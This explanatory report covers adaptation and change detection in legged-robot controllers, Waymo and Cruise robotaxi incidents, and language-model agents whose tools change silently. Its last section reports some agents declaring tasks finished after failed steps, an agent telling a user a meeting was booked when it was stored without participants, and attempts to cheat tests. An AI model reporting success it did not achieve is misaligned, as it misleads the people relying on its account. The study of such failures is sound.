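A recurrent network summarises the recent observations in a vector h. The router gives each expert i a score gᵢ(h), and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

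wᵢ = exp(gᵢ(h)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ(h)).

The robot's action is the weighted sum

a = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(h),

where fᵢ(h) is the set of 12 joint angles that expert i proposes. If two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 propose knee angles of 40° and 60°, the command is 46°. All six experts contribute at every step, whereas the router in a large language model usually activates only a few.

Huang and colleagues compared the mixture with a single network that had the same total number of parameters, and with their own implementation of RMA.

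| Simulated course | Mixture of experts | Single network | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obstacles, both gaits | 87.9% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Bars, on four legs | 88.6% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low barriers, on four legs | 92.4% | 26.4% | 5.8% |
| Slopes, on four legs | 95.6% | 98.8% | 43.7% |
| Slopes, on two legs | 96.1% | 50.4% | 0% |

RMA's scores of zero are weak evidence about inferring conditions from movement, because the mixture and the single network also infer conditions this way. Huang and colleagues attribute RMA's low scores to its simpler network, which its designers had not built for walking on two legs.

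The comparison with the single network is more informative. Tasks that share one network's weights can interfere with each other during training, as in catastrophic forgetting. The researchers measured this by comparing the directions in which different tasks pushed the weights, from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). The figure for crossing bars on four legs and climbing a slope on two was −0.13 in the single network and 0.28 in the mixture.

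A mixture of experts can do worse than a single network. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (Affonso, Angarola and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for a four-legged robot on six terrains. With a depth camera, a mixture succeeded in 96.3% of simulated runs and a single network in 88.5%. Without the camera, the mixture succeeded in 77.8% and the single network in 83.0%. A likely reason for the difference from MoE-Loco is that MoE-Loco's router receives the command to walk on two legs or four, which already separates the most different tasks. The blind robot had to touch a new terrain before its router received any information about it.

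### Terrains, gaits or phases of a stride

In MoE-Loco, the experts corresponded more closely to gaits than to terrains. When Huang and colleagues plotted the router's weights, walking on two legs and walking on four formed separate clusters. Slopes and pits lay close to flat ground because the robot crosses all three with a similar gait. Bars, low barriers and stairs lay further away. Similarly, each of the three experts of the humanoid policy in *MoRE* (2025) has a distinct gait.

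Experts can also specialise in parts of a movement. In *Quadruped Agile Locomotion*, Ziegltrum, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used 16 experts, with four active at a time, and found signs that the experts' weights rose and fell with the robot's stride. A regular rise and fall in the weights may therefore reflect only the robot's stride, not a change in its conditions.

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-MoE*, report that experts often fail to specialise clearly when they train together in the usual way. In *CMoE*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the weights in an ordinary mixture barely changed as a humanoid moved from hurdles to a slope, stairs and gaps. They added a training objective that keeps the weights similar on similar terrain and separates them otherwise. The weights then formed clear terrain clusters, with ascending and descending stairs far apart.

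This objective also improved the walking. The humanoid crossed gaps in 97% of simulated runs, compared with 82% for the ordinary mixture and 22% for a single network of the same size. Most of the gain over the single network came from the ordinary mixture, whose weights were nearly flat, so better performance is not evidence that the experts have specialised.

### What an auditor can read

A log of RMA's code would contain eight unlabelled numbers, updated ten times a second. Kumar and colleagues plotted the first and fifth while the robot crossed the oily sheet. Both shifted when the robot began to slip, about two seconds into the run. The gait then recovered its rhythm, but both numbers stayed at their new values while the robot was on the oil. When the researchers threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back, the second and seventh numbers jumped and stayed changed.

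An auditor could use such a record to time the response and check whether it lasted. Identifying the cause is harder because each plot shows only one run and two of the eight numbers, which is not enough to establish that the first number represents slipperiness. Training also doesn't fix what each number represents, so a retrained copy of RMA could encode friction differently.

Expert weights are easier to interpret because each one shows a particular component's share of the action. Affonso and colleagues plotted them along a course with known terrain boundaries. The weights changed quickly near each boundary and settled in between, with several experts active at once. Each terrain had its own pattern, but the patterns overlapped, so no expert could be matched to a single terrain such as stairs. Flat weights do not prove that the robot failed to adapt, because every expert also receives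 the observations and can change its output while its share stays the same.

Designers can make the record clearer by naming the experts in advance. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) followed RMA's approach to train a detector that identifies failed legs from recent movement. Its diagnosis activates one of four experts, which cover no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg and two failed hind legs. A log would record the diagnosis and the response in words an engineer can check. In simulation, this policy earned more reward than a single network in all the fault conditions, with the largest lead when both hind legs were disabled. The researchers also demonstrated it on a real Go2, but they report rewards, not how often or how quickly the detector was right.

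With named experts, researchers can also measure the effect of the router's mistakes. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (2026) assigns five experts to rough ground, ascending stairs, descending stairs, gaps and hurdles, and trains the router as a terrain classifier. Running the same experts once with the true terrain label and once with the router's prediction shows how much the wrong predictions reduce performance.

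However, selecting one expert at a time can make the robot move less smoothly. Affonso and colleagues compared their mixture with a selector that always knew the true terrain and chose among separate terrain specialists. Around each switch, jerk (how abruptly the commanded motion changes) peaked at 2,140 rad/s³ with the selector and 890 rad/s³ with the mixture. The mixture completed the course in 14 of 15 runs and the selector in 11. Because the specialists were trained separately, the experiment does not show how much of the jerk came from switching and how much from incompatible gaits.

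### Removing an expert or fixing the weights

Affonso and colleagues replaced the router's weights with equal weights for all six experts and left everything else unchanged. The success rate fell to 2.2%, so the policy depends on its learned weights. But the experts had never trained with equal weights, and almost any unfamiliar combination might have made the robot fall. Fixing the weights at their usual values for flat ground while the robot climbs stairs would better test whether the policy needs to change them.

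Ma and colleagues suspected that Expert 1 handled climbing, because its weight rose on upward slopes and hurdles. When they removed its output, the robot tried to lift its leg at ascending stairs but stumbled and fell. It could still walk down stairs. This selective failure supports their interpretation more strongly than a general collapse would, but Expert 1 had little weight on the way down, so removing it there was bound to have little effect. Giving its weight to another expert on the way up would help show whether the robot needs Expert 1's particular skill or just a full-strength command.

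Huang and colleagues produced a new behaviour by keeping only two of MoE-Loco's experts, one that seemed to handle balance and one that seemed to lift a front leg, and doubling the second one's weight. With no further training, the robot walked while periodically kicking a ball with a front leg. Predicting a new behaviour from the experts' supposed roles is good evidence that those roles are real, although the researchers chose this pair by hand and showed only one combination.

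The main intervention on RMA was switching off the adaptation module, which shows that the code matters but not what its individual numbers do. An auditor could test that by giving the robot the code for oil while it walks on dry ground, or by changing one number at a time. Kumar and colleagues don't report either test.

### Outside the conditions of training

An adaptive policy can respond well to conditions within its training range without a separate change detector. It can also work somewhat outside that range, as RMA did with stairs and a 12 kg load. Guo and Gao (2025), in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, trained a controller with clean sensor readings and only a few settings for the robot's dynamics. The controller coped with several unfamiliar dynamics and with noisy sensors.

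Neither the code nor the expert weights can indicate that the robot's conditions match none of those it was trained on. RMA's adaptation module outputs eight numbers whatever the robot is standing on, and a softmax router's weights always add up to 1. On unfamiliar ground covered with irregular blocks, Affonso and colleagues' mixture succeeded in 73.3% of runs, compared with 53.3% for a single network without a camera and 37.8% for a single network with one. The camera had helped on the training terrains, but here it apparently misled the policy. The researchers also warn that outdoor light and errors in close-range depth readings can cause their router to select the wrong mixture, which makes the robot jerk.

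A robot's behaviour sometimes hints that its conditions have changed. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), a humanoid slowed down before a 0.55-metre gap and lowered its body before a drop, although no reward explicitly encouraged this caution. The gap and a 0.6-metre drop were outside its training range. The researchers suspect that uncertainty about the terrain made it slow down. An auditor could not rely on slowing as an alarm, since a robot can slow down for many reasons.

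The critic, a network that estimates future reward during training, provides a more direct signal. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) adds a training term that makes the variance of the critic's estimates more informative, and flags any step where that variance exceeds the 95% envelope for normal conditions. When the researchers loaded a simulated four-legged robot beyond its trained range or made the floor too slippery, the variance separated clearly from its normal values. With ordinary training, the normal and abnormal values overlapped too much for safety monitoring. If about one normal step in twenty crosses the threshold, a robot would still have to accumulate evidence over several steps, as CUSUM does, before acting.

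In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of signal to trigger a fallback. Their Go2 normally uses a depth camera to jump gaps and climb platforms. A network estimates the terrain from the images and how uncertain that estimate is, and a gate uses both to score how reliable the images are. If the score falls below 0.5, the gate blocks the visual input and the robot walks by body sensing alone. The gate restores vision only when the score reaches 0.8, which keeps the robot from switching rapidly between the two modes.

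In simulation with severely corrupted images, the robot crossed ordinary terrain in 95% to 100% of runs. A version without the gate and the uncertainty estimate did so in 73% to 96%, and a version that had never practised walking without vision failed every time. Most of the benefit came from that practice, while the gate and the uncertainty estimate together added at most 22 percentage points. Wang and colleagues left gaps and platforms out of this test because a robot that can't see them can't prepare for them. Stopping would be a safer fallback there than walking without vision.

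On the real robot, Wang and colleagues covered the camera, shone a flashlight into it and waved a mirror in front of it, among other tests. The robot kept walking in nearly all of them, but on stairs with strong motion blur it succeeded in only three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second. The gate learned from hand-designed image faults, although it also rejected two kinds it had not been trained on. The researchers caution that the uncertainty estimate is a relative signal, not a calibrated probability that the camera is wrong. The estimate also rose in mid-jump over a gap, when the images were clean but the edge had left the camera's view.

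## Robotaxis in a blackout, a flood and a construction zone

A walking robot that can't trust its camera can usually stop without doing much harm, but a driverless car that stops may block an ambulance in an intersection. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, cars run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, handled several unusual conditions badly. Regulators and city officials collected enough evidence to distinguish, at least in part, failures to recognise a condition from wrong responses to it.

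### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post about the outage, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car also sends a confirmation request to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the car but does not drive it. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its service.

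The car stays where it is until an agent answers. Waymo (2026) says agents usually answer promptly, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. According to the filing's timeline of the outage, some signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to call cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above usual, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or bring them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out. Waymo does not explain in the filing why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed.

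Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, including at least two cars moved by first responders. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is almost twice the number of Waymo cars in the area, so it probably counted each stop as a separate car.

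Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, that would be fewer than one stop for every four crossings. The true rate was lower, since Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers.

A stopped car can still do harm. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials described at least three Waymo cars that hindered emergency services. According to SFCTA, the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, told the hearing that the company "did not perform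 well in that regard".

Waymo maintains that its cars recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases, and nothing in the public evidence contradicts this. The rule of treating those signals as four-way stops was also sound. The fallback failed because it left cars stopped in traffic when nobody was free to answer their requests.

### When every car needs help at once

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). An example with invented numbers and a similar ratio shows how such a team can have plenty of spare capacity on ordinary days and still fail in a blackout.

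Suppose 20 agents serve 800 cars, and each request occupies one agent for one minute, so the team can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every two hours on average, independently of the other cars. The team receives 800/120, or about 6.7 requests a minute, a third of its capacity. Requests will sometimes arrive together by chance, but the standard formula for such a queue (Erlang C) predicts that only about one request in 40,000 would find all 20 agents busy.

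Then the power fails, and each car meets a dark signal and sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. Now 80 requests arrive each minute and the team answers 20, so at first the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. It levels off only because a waiting car sends no new requests. Let N be the number of cars, c the number of agents, s the time an agent needs for each request, T the driving time between requests and R the time from request to answer. An overloaded team answers c/s requests a minute, so each car's turn comes round every N × s/c minutes:

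T + R = N × s/c, which gives R = 800 × 1/20 − 10 = 30 minutes.

Each car drives for 10 minutes and then stands still for 30. At any moment, about 600 of the 800 cars are stationary.

Doubling the staff to 40 would cut the wait to 10 minutes, and removing the queue would take about 73 agents, almost four times the original team. Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper. If the cars asked for confirmation at only one dark signal in eight, the original 20 agents would receive at most 10 requests a minute and would have time to spare.

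The team in the example was large enough when cars needed help independently, because the peaks and troughs in demand mostly cancel out across 800 cars. A blackout raises every car's need for help at the same moment. Adding cars and agents in proportion makes ordinary service smoother but doesn't reduce this risk, because the extra cars are at dark signals too. In San Francisco, the blackout also cut power at Waymo's own facilities, and the hotline that responders needed to get cars moved became congested.

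The real overload probably differed from this example. Seven thousand crossings over eleven hours average about 11 a minute, which even the invented team could have handled if each took one minute, so the actual backlog must have involved a sharp peak, slower answers, fewer available agents or many requests about other things. Waymo's filing doesn't include the numbers of requests and agents or the waiting times, so an outsider can't tell which cause mattered most.

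The remedies address both the number of requests and the time Waymo took to react. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, which lets Waymo detect a change across the fleet. During the blackout, each car had recognised the dark signal in front of it, but Waymo took almost an hour from the start of the surge in requests to suspend rides. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out" to an agent about dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

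The regional marking removes a human check from many crossings at once, so it is safe only if the cars judge dark intersections well without help. The best evidence for that would be how often human agents had told a car not to proceed when proceeding would have been a mistake, but neither the filing nor the blog post includes this number.

### Flood water and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. Waymo described the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in a safety defect notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

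The software detected the water but responded to it inadequately. It had classed the water as only "potentially" impassable. Slowing down is a natural compromise when a detector is unsure, but it is not necessarily safer than stopping. A car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control, whereas stopping for a shallow puddle only wastes time, provided that nothing hits the car from behind.

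The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when high-speed roads were more likely to be flooded. These measures made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not correct how they respond to it. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

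Waymo told the *Los Angeles Times* that it had found "an area of improvement" and that safety was its priority. According to company figures in the newspaper's article, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, over 170 million driverless miles. Floods account for a tiny share of those miles, so the cars could have a serious fault in floods and still have a strong average.

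The recall over freeway construction zones, which covered 3,871 vehicles, is harder to classify because it combines two groups of events. One group consists of six detection failures in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. The report attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If the software recognised the zone but swerved into it to avoid another hazard, the fault was in its response rather than its detection. The report does not say which explanation applies to each of the seven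 events.

To fix this, Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also made remote agents better able to help a car that has entered a zone. The capacity problem from the blackout could recur here on a smaller scale. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, as five did in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, so their requests for help are likely to come in clusters.

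Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events and lifted the restriction after making operational changes that improved the cars' awareness of closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area events and resumed on 25 June, when the software update was under way. In a statement that EVwire quotes, the company stressed that it had imposed the restriction voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators itself.

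### Cruise's manoeuvre after a collision

An earlier accident shows how a car can detect an event, misjudge its type and so choose a manoeuvre that increases the harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath.

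The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what happened next in a technical review, which Cruise published in January 2024 together with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The car's software detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over and clear the lane. The car therefore moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. The right response to running someone over would have been to stay still.

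Pulling over is itself a fallback. It is the right choice after many minor collisions, and in the San Francisco blackout a Waymo car that pulled over would have caused less trouble than one that stopped in an intersection. Whether a fallback is safe depends on the context, so a system must diagnose the situation correctly to choose between fallbacks, just as it must to choose between ordinary modules. In this case, some of the evidence needed for that diagnosis was available. Exponent found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view, but the software did not keep track of them.

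The accident also shows why an auditor needs the full record. Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA left out the dragging, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the car had braked for a pedestrian and stopped. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports.

### School buses and a fix under review

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them. Waymo had changed the cars' software, while the context on the road had stayed the same.

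Waymo explains the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car that had detected a school bus and was correctly waiting for it could wrongly conclude that it was in the bus's way. The feature then overrode the decision to wait, and the car drove on to clear the path.

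The first event Waymo later attributed to this fault occurred on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. In a statement to KSAT for *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this area.

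The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by then, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that a 20th citation came after the date of the fix (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*).

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

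In the blackout, the human agents were too slow because too many cars needed them. In Austin, an agent gave a wrong answer, and the car abandoned a correct response because of it. Adding agents would not prevent such errors, and pressure to answer quickly could make them more likely. A safer design would let an agent's answer make the car more cautious but require stronger evidence before the answer could override a stop for children. The driverless-car companies had assured Senator Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on this.

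On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy from an earlier recall was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. In the opening document, RQ26006, the agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

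Neither the query nor the fact that most incidents came after the fix is enough to show that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. The cars could therefore have become much safer around buses and still have had more incidents after the fix than before. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes, as the one in January did. However, the absence of citations since March is weaker evidence than an absence of violations would be, because a citation requires someone to record the event and issue a ticket, and schools close for the summer.

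The important measure is the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the fix. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters, so it may be able to calculate the rate, but the public can't. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post describing the opening document, reports that the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

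### How outsiders checked the responses

NHTSA's demand for information about the school buses is a good model of what an audit of a driverless car requires. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it, along with the car's planned path, its speed and the movements it predicted for other road users. It also asks for the software version, the time of any request for remote help, video of the remote agent's involvement and an explanation of each decision.

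With these logs and explanations, an investigator can tell whether the car never recognised the bus, predicted that the bus would move, or followed bad advice. NHTSA also requested the results of Waymo's own tests and simulations, but it did not ask for a working copy of the software to run its own. For now, only Waymo can intervene by replaying the same scene with the old and new versions of the software, or with the remote agent's answer reversed, and comparing what the car does.

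Recall reports are public and much shorter. They contain the company's own account of the cause and the dates of its decisions, which are enough to compare how quickly it responded.

| Fault | First event in the recall report | First restriction or fix reached the cars | Software fix on all affected cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
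| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | After a review began on 20 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

An operator can keep its cars out of a dangerous context in less than a day, but repairing how they respond to it takes weeks. In the school bus case, the recall report lists no such restriction during the six weeks between the first known event and the start of the update. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

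NHTSA also checked late. It opened its first investigation after a media report about a car in Atlanta, and Waymo had installed the update on every car before deciding to file a recall. Medical regulators, by contrast, can approve a plan for software changes in advance.

At a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's lawyer declined to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed both in its filing but said it was not giving up its claim to keep such data confidential in future. It also asked the commission in that filing to let established operators submit their data annually instead of quarterly.

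The figure of 1,593 stops also leaves out how long each stop lasted, which is the most important measure of the harm. It counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one and excludes anything shorter than two minutes. Waymo adds that without an expert's review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help. At the March hearing, its representatives would not tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond, SFCTA reports. They also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although The Voice of San Francisco reports that the worldwide total, about 70 agents, emerged under questioning. That total does not show how many agents were free to help in San Francisco at 5 p.m. on 20 December.

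Waymo answers its critics mainly by citing its safety record. The company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. These figures are strong evidence about ordinary driving, but a regulator that relied on crash rates would have missed the delayed ambulance and the illegally passed school buses, because neither problem involved a crash.

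## Language-model agents whose tools change without notice

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a calendar service or a computer's command line. It reads a short definition of each tool, writes a call and reads the reply. Whoever runs the tool can rename a field or reverse a scale at any time. A Waymo car could detect that a traffic light was dark, but a language-model agent may have no sign that a tool has changed, because the reply can be exactly the same before and after.

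Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for describing and calling tools. An agent and a server agree on a version of MCP when they connect, but *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) points out that this version applies only to the protocol. A call can therefore still have the right format even though the program behind the tool has changed and now sends the data somewhere else.

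Two experiments from late 2026 tested how agents cope with unannounced tool changes. In the first, many of the changes produced an error message or an odd result that the agent could investigate. In the second, the tool accepted outdated calls with no sign that anything had changed.

### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a Linux terminal. An arbitrary change to such a computer might not affect the agent at all, or might make its task impossible. Their system, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), avoids both problems by starting from a run that succeeded. It uses the language model GPT-5.5 for every step that needs judgement:

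1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt passes an automatic test.
2. An analyser reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as that a certain folder was writable.
3. AGNI picks a change that would break one of these assumptions, builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution. The instructions and the success criterion stay the same.
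4. It runs both reference solutions in the altered environment. The old one must fail and the new one must pass.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times with no hint about the change. At least one attempt must pass, and every passing attempt must show a genuine adaptation. AGNI discards the task if any attempt tries to cheat the test.

In one task, the agent has to count how many lines in some log files contain ERROR, how many contain WARNING and how many contain INFO. AGNI stored the same files in a different text encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters. An ordinary search then returns zero, with no error message. In one run, the small model GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the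 same kind of search and reported that the words did not occur.

The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the altered ones. Singh and colleagues also ran the altered tasks with the change disclosed in the instructions, but without advice on what to do about it. The recovery fraction is the share of the gap that disclosure wins back:

recovery fraction = (success when told − success when not told) / adaptation gap.

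If an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered tasks, and 80% of the altered tasks when told of the change, the gap is 30 points and the recovery fraction is 20/30, or two thirds.

The table shows the results on 140 pairs of tasks, with five attempts at each task. (Rounding explains the small mismatch in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's row.)

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap (points) |
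|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well models adapted to changes. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below them on the altered ones. On two other sets of tasks, the average gaps were 26.0 and 16.5 points.

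AGNI keeps only changes that break the original solution, so the gap measures how much damage such changes do, not how often they occur. Using GPT-5.5 to build the changes could also bias its own score. It could lower the score because the changes target GPT-5.5's usual approach, or raise it because GPT-5.5 had already solved every altered task at least once. The changes also affected the other models, which touched the altered component in more than 90% of their runs.

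### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

Telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to work out what had changed. The rest came from tasks that the agents failed even when they knew.

An agent can fail to notice that something is wrong, to find the cause, or to change its method. To find out where runs failed, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on altered tasks. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was unexpected in 80.6% of runs, and Grok-4.20 did so in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its method in 77.5%, compared with only 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

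The weaker agents often retried failed methods instead of diagnosing the problem. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed method, or a superficial variant of it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a failed or partly failed step in 31% of runs. In one task, a launch command called nohup had stopped working. One GPT-5.4-mini run read the log and then started the server without nohup, while another kept retrying commands that contained it.

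Agents that revised their method after a diagnosis succeeded more often than those that revised without one (64% against 20% for Grok-4.20). The diagnosis may not have caused the success, because some changes are both easier to diagnose and easier to work around. More reasoning before each action helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

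### When "attendees" becomes "guests"

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the error messages. In their main example, an agent schedules a meeting through a calendar service and lists the participants in a field called "attendees", as the service requires. The service then renames the field to "guests". On the next request, the agent receives an updated tool definition that lists "guests", but it writes "attendees" again. The service ignores the unrecognized field, stores a meeting with no participants and replies that it has accepted the call. The agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled. An agent that has never used the calendar reads the definition, writes "guests" and succeeds.

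Silent failures of this kind do occur in production services. Xu and colleagues cite SilentProbe, a study in which four of five tested production endpoints ignored an unknown field without returning an error. Of the 61 rules that the services stated only in prose, 44 failed silently, compared with none of the 111 rules that a machine could check.

The experiment had three arms, all with the same final task. In the first, the agent had no experience of the service. In the second, it had just completed a similar task on the current version. In the third, it had completed that similar task on the other version, so its experience was out of date. This experience came from the agent's own work, and an earlier task counted only if the agent had done it correctly. Six models completed over 12,000 runs on small artificial calendar, task-list and mail services.

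| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation: the range of a number, but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, and the tool definition shows the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete documentation, which alone gives the field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, which alone gives the meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |

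With incomplete documentation, an agent might learn that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is highest. Agents without earlier experience followed their own default and succeeded when it matched the tool's rule. They chose the right month in every run when January was month 1, but in only 40% of runs when it was month 0. The experienced agents had heard the rule from the user in the earlier task and had no indication that it had since been reversed. Their first attempt was reasonable, but they failed to check the outcome. Writing "attendees" when the tool's definition lists "guests" is harder to excuse, because the agent can see the correct name.

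A detector like the one in MBCD, the robot algorithm that compares predicted with observed results, would miss the change if it monitored only the service's replies. The service replies to an outdated call exactly as it does to a correct one, so the log-likelihood ratio is zero at every step and CUSUM never raises an alarm. The change is visible in the stored event, which the agent has to request.

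### Why experience reduces checking

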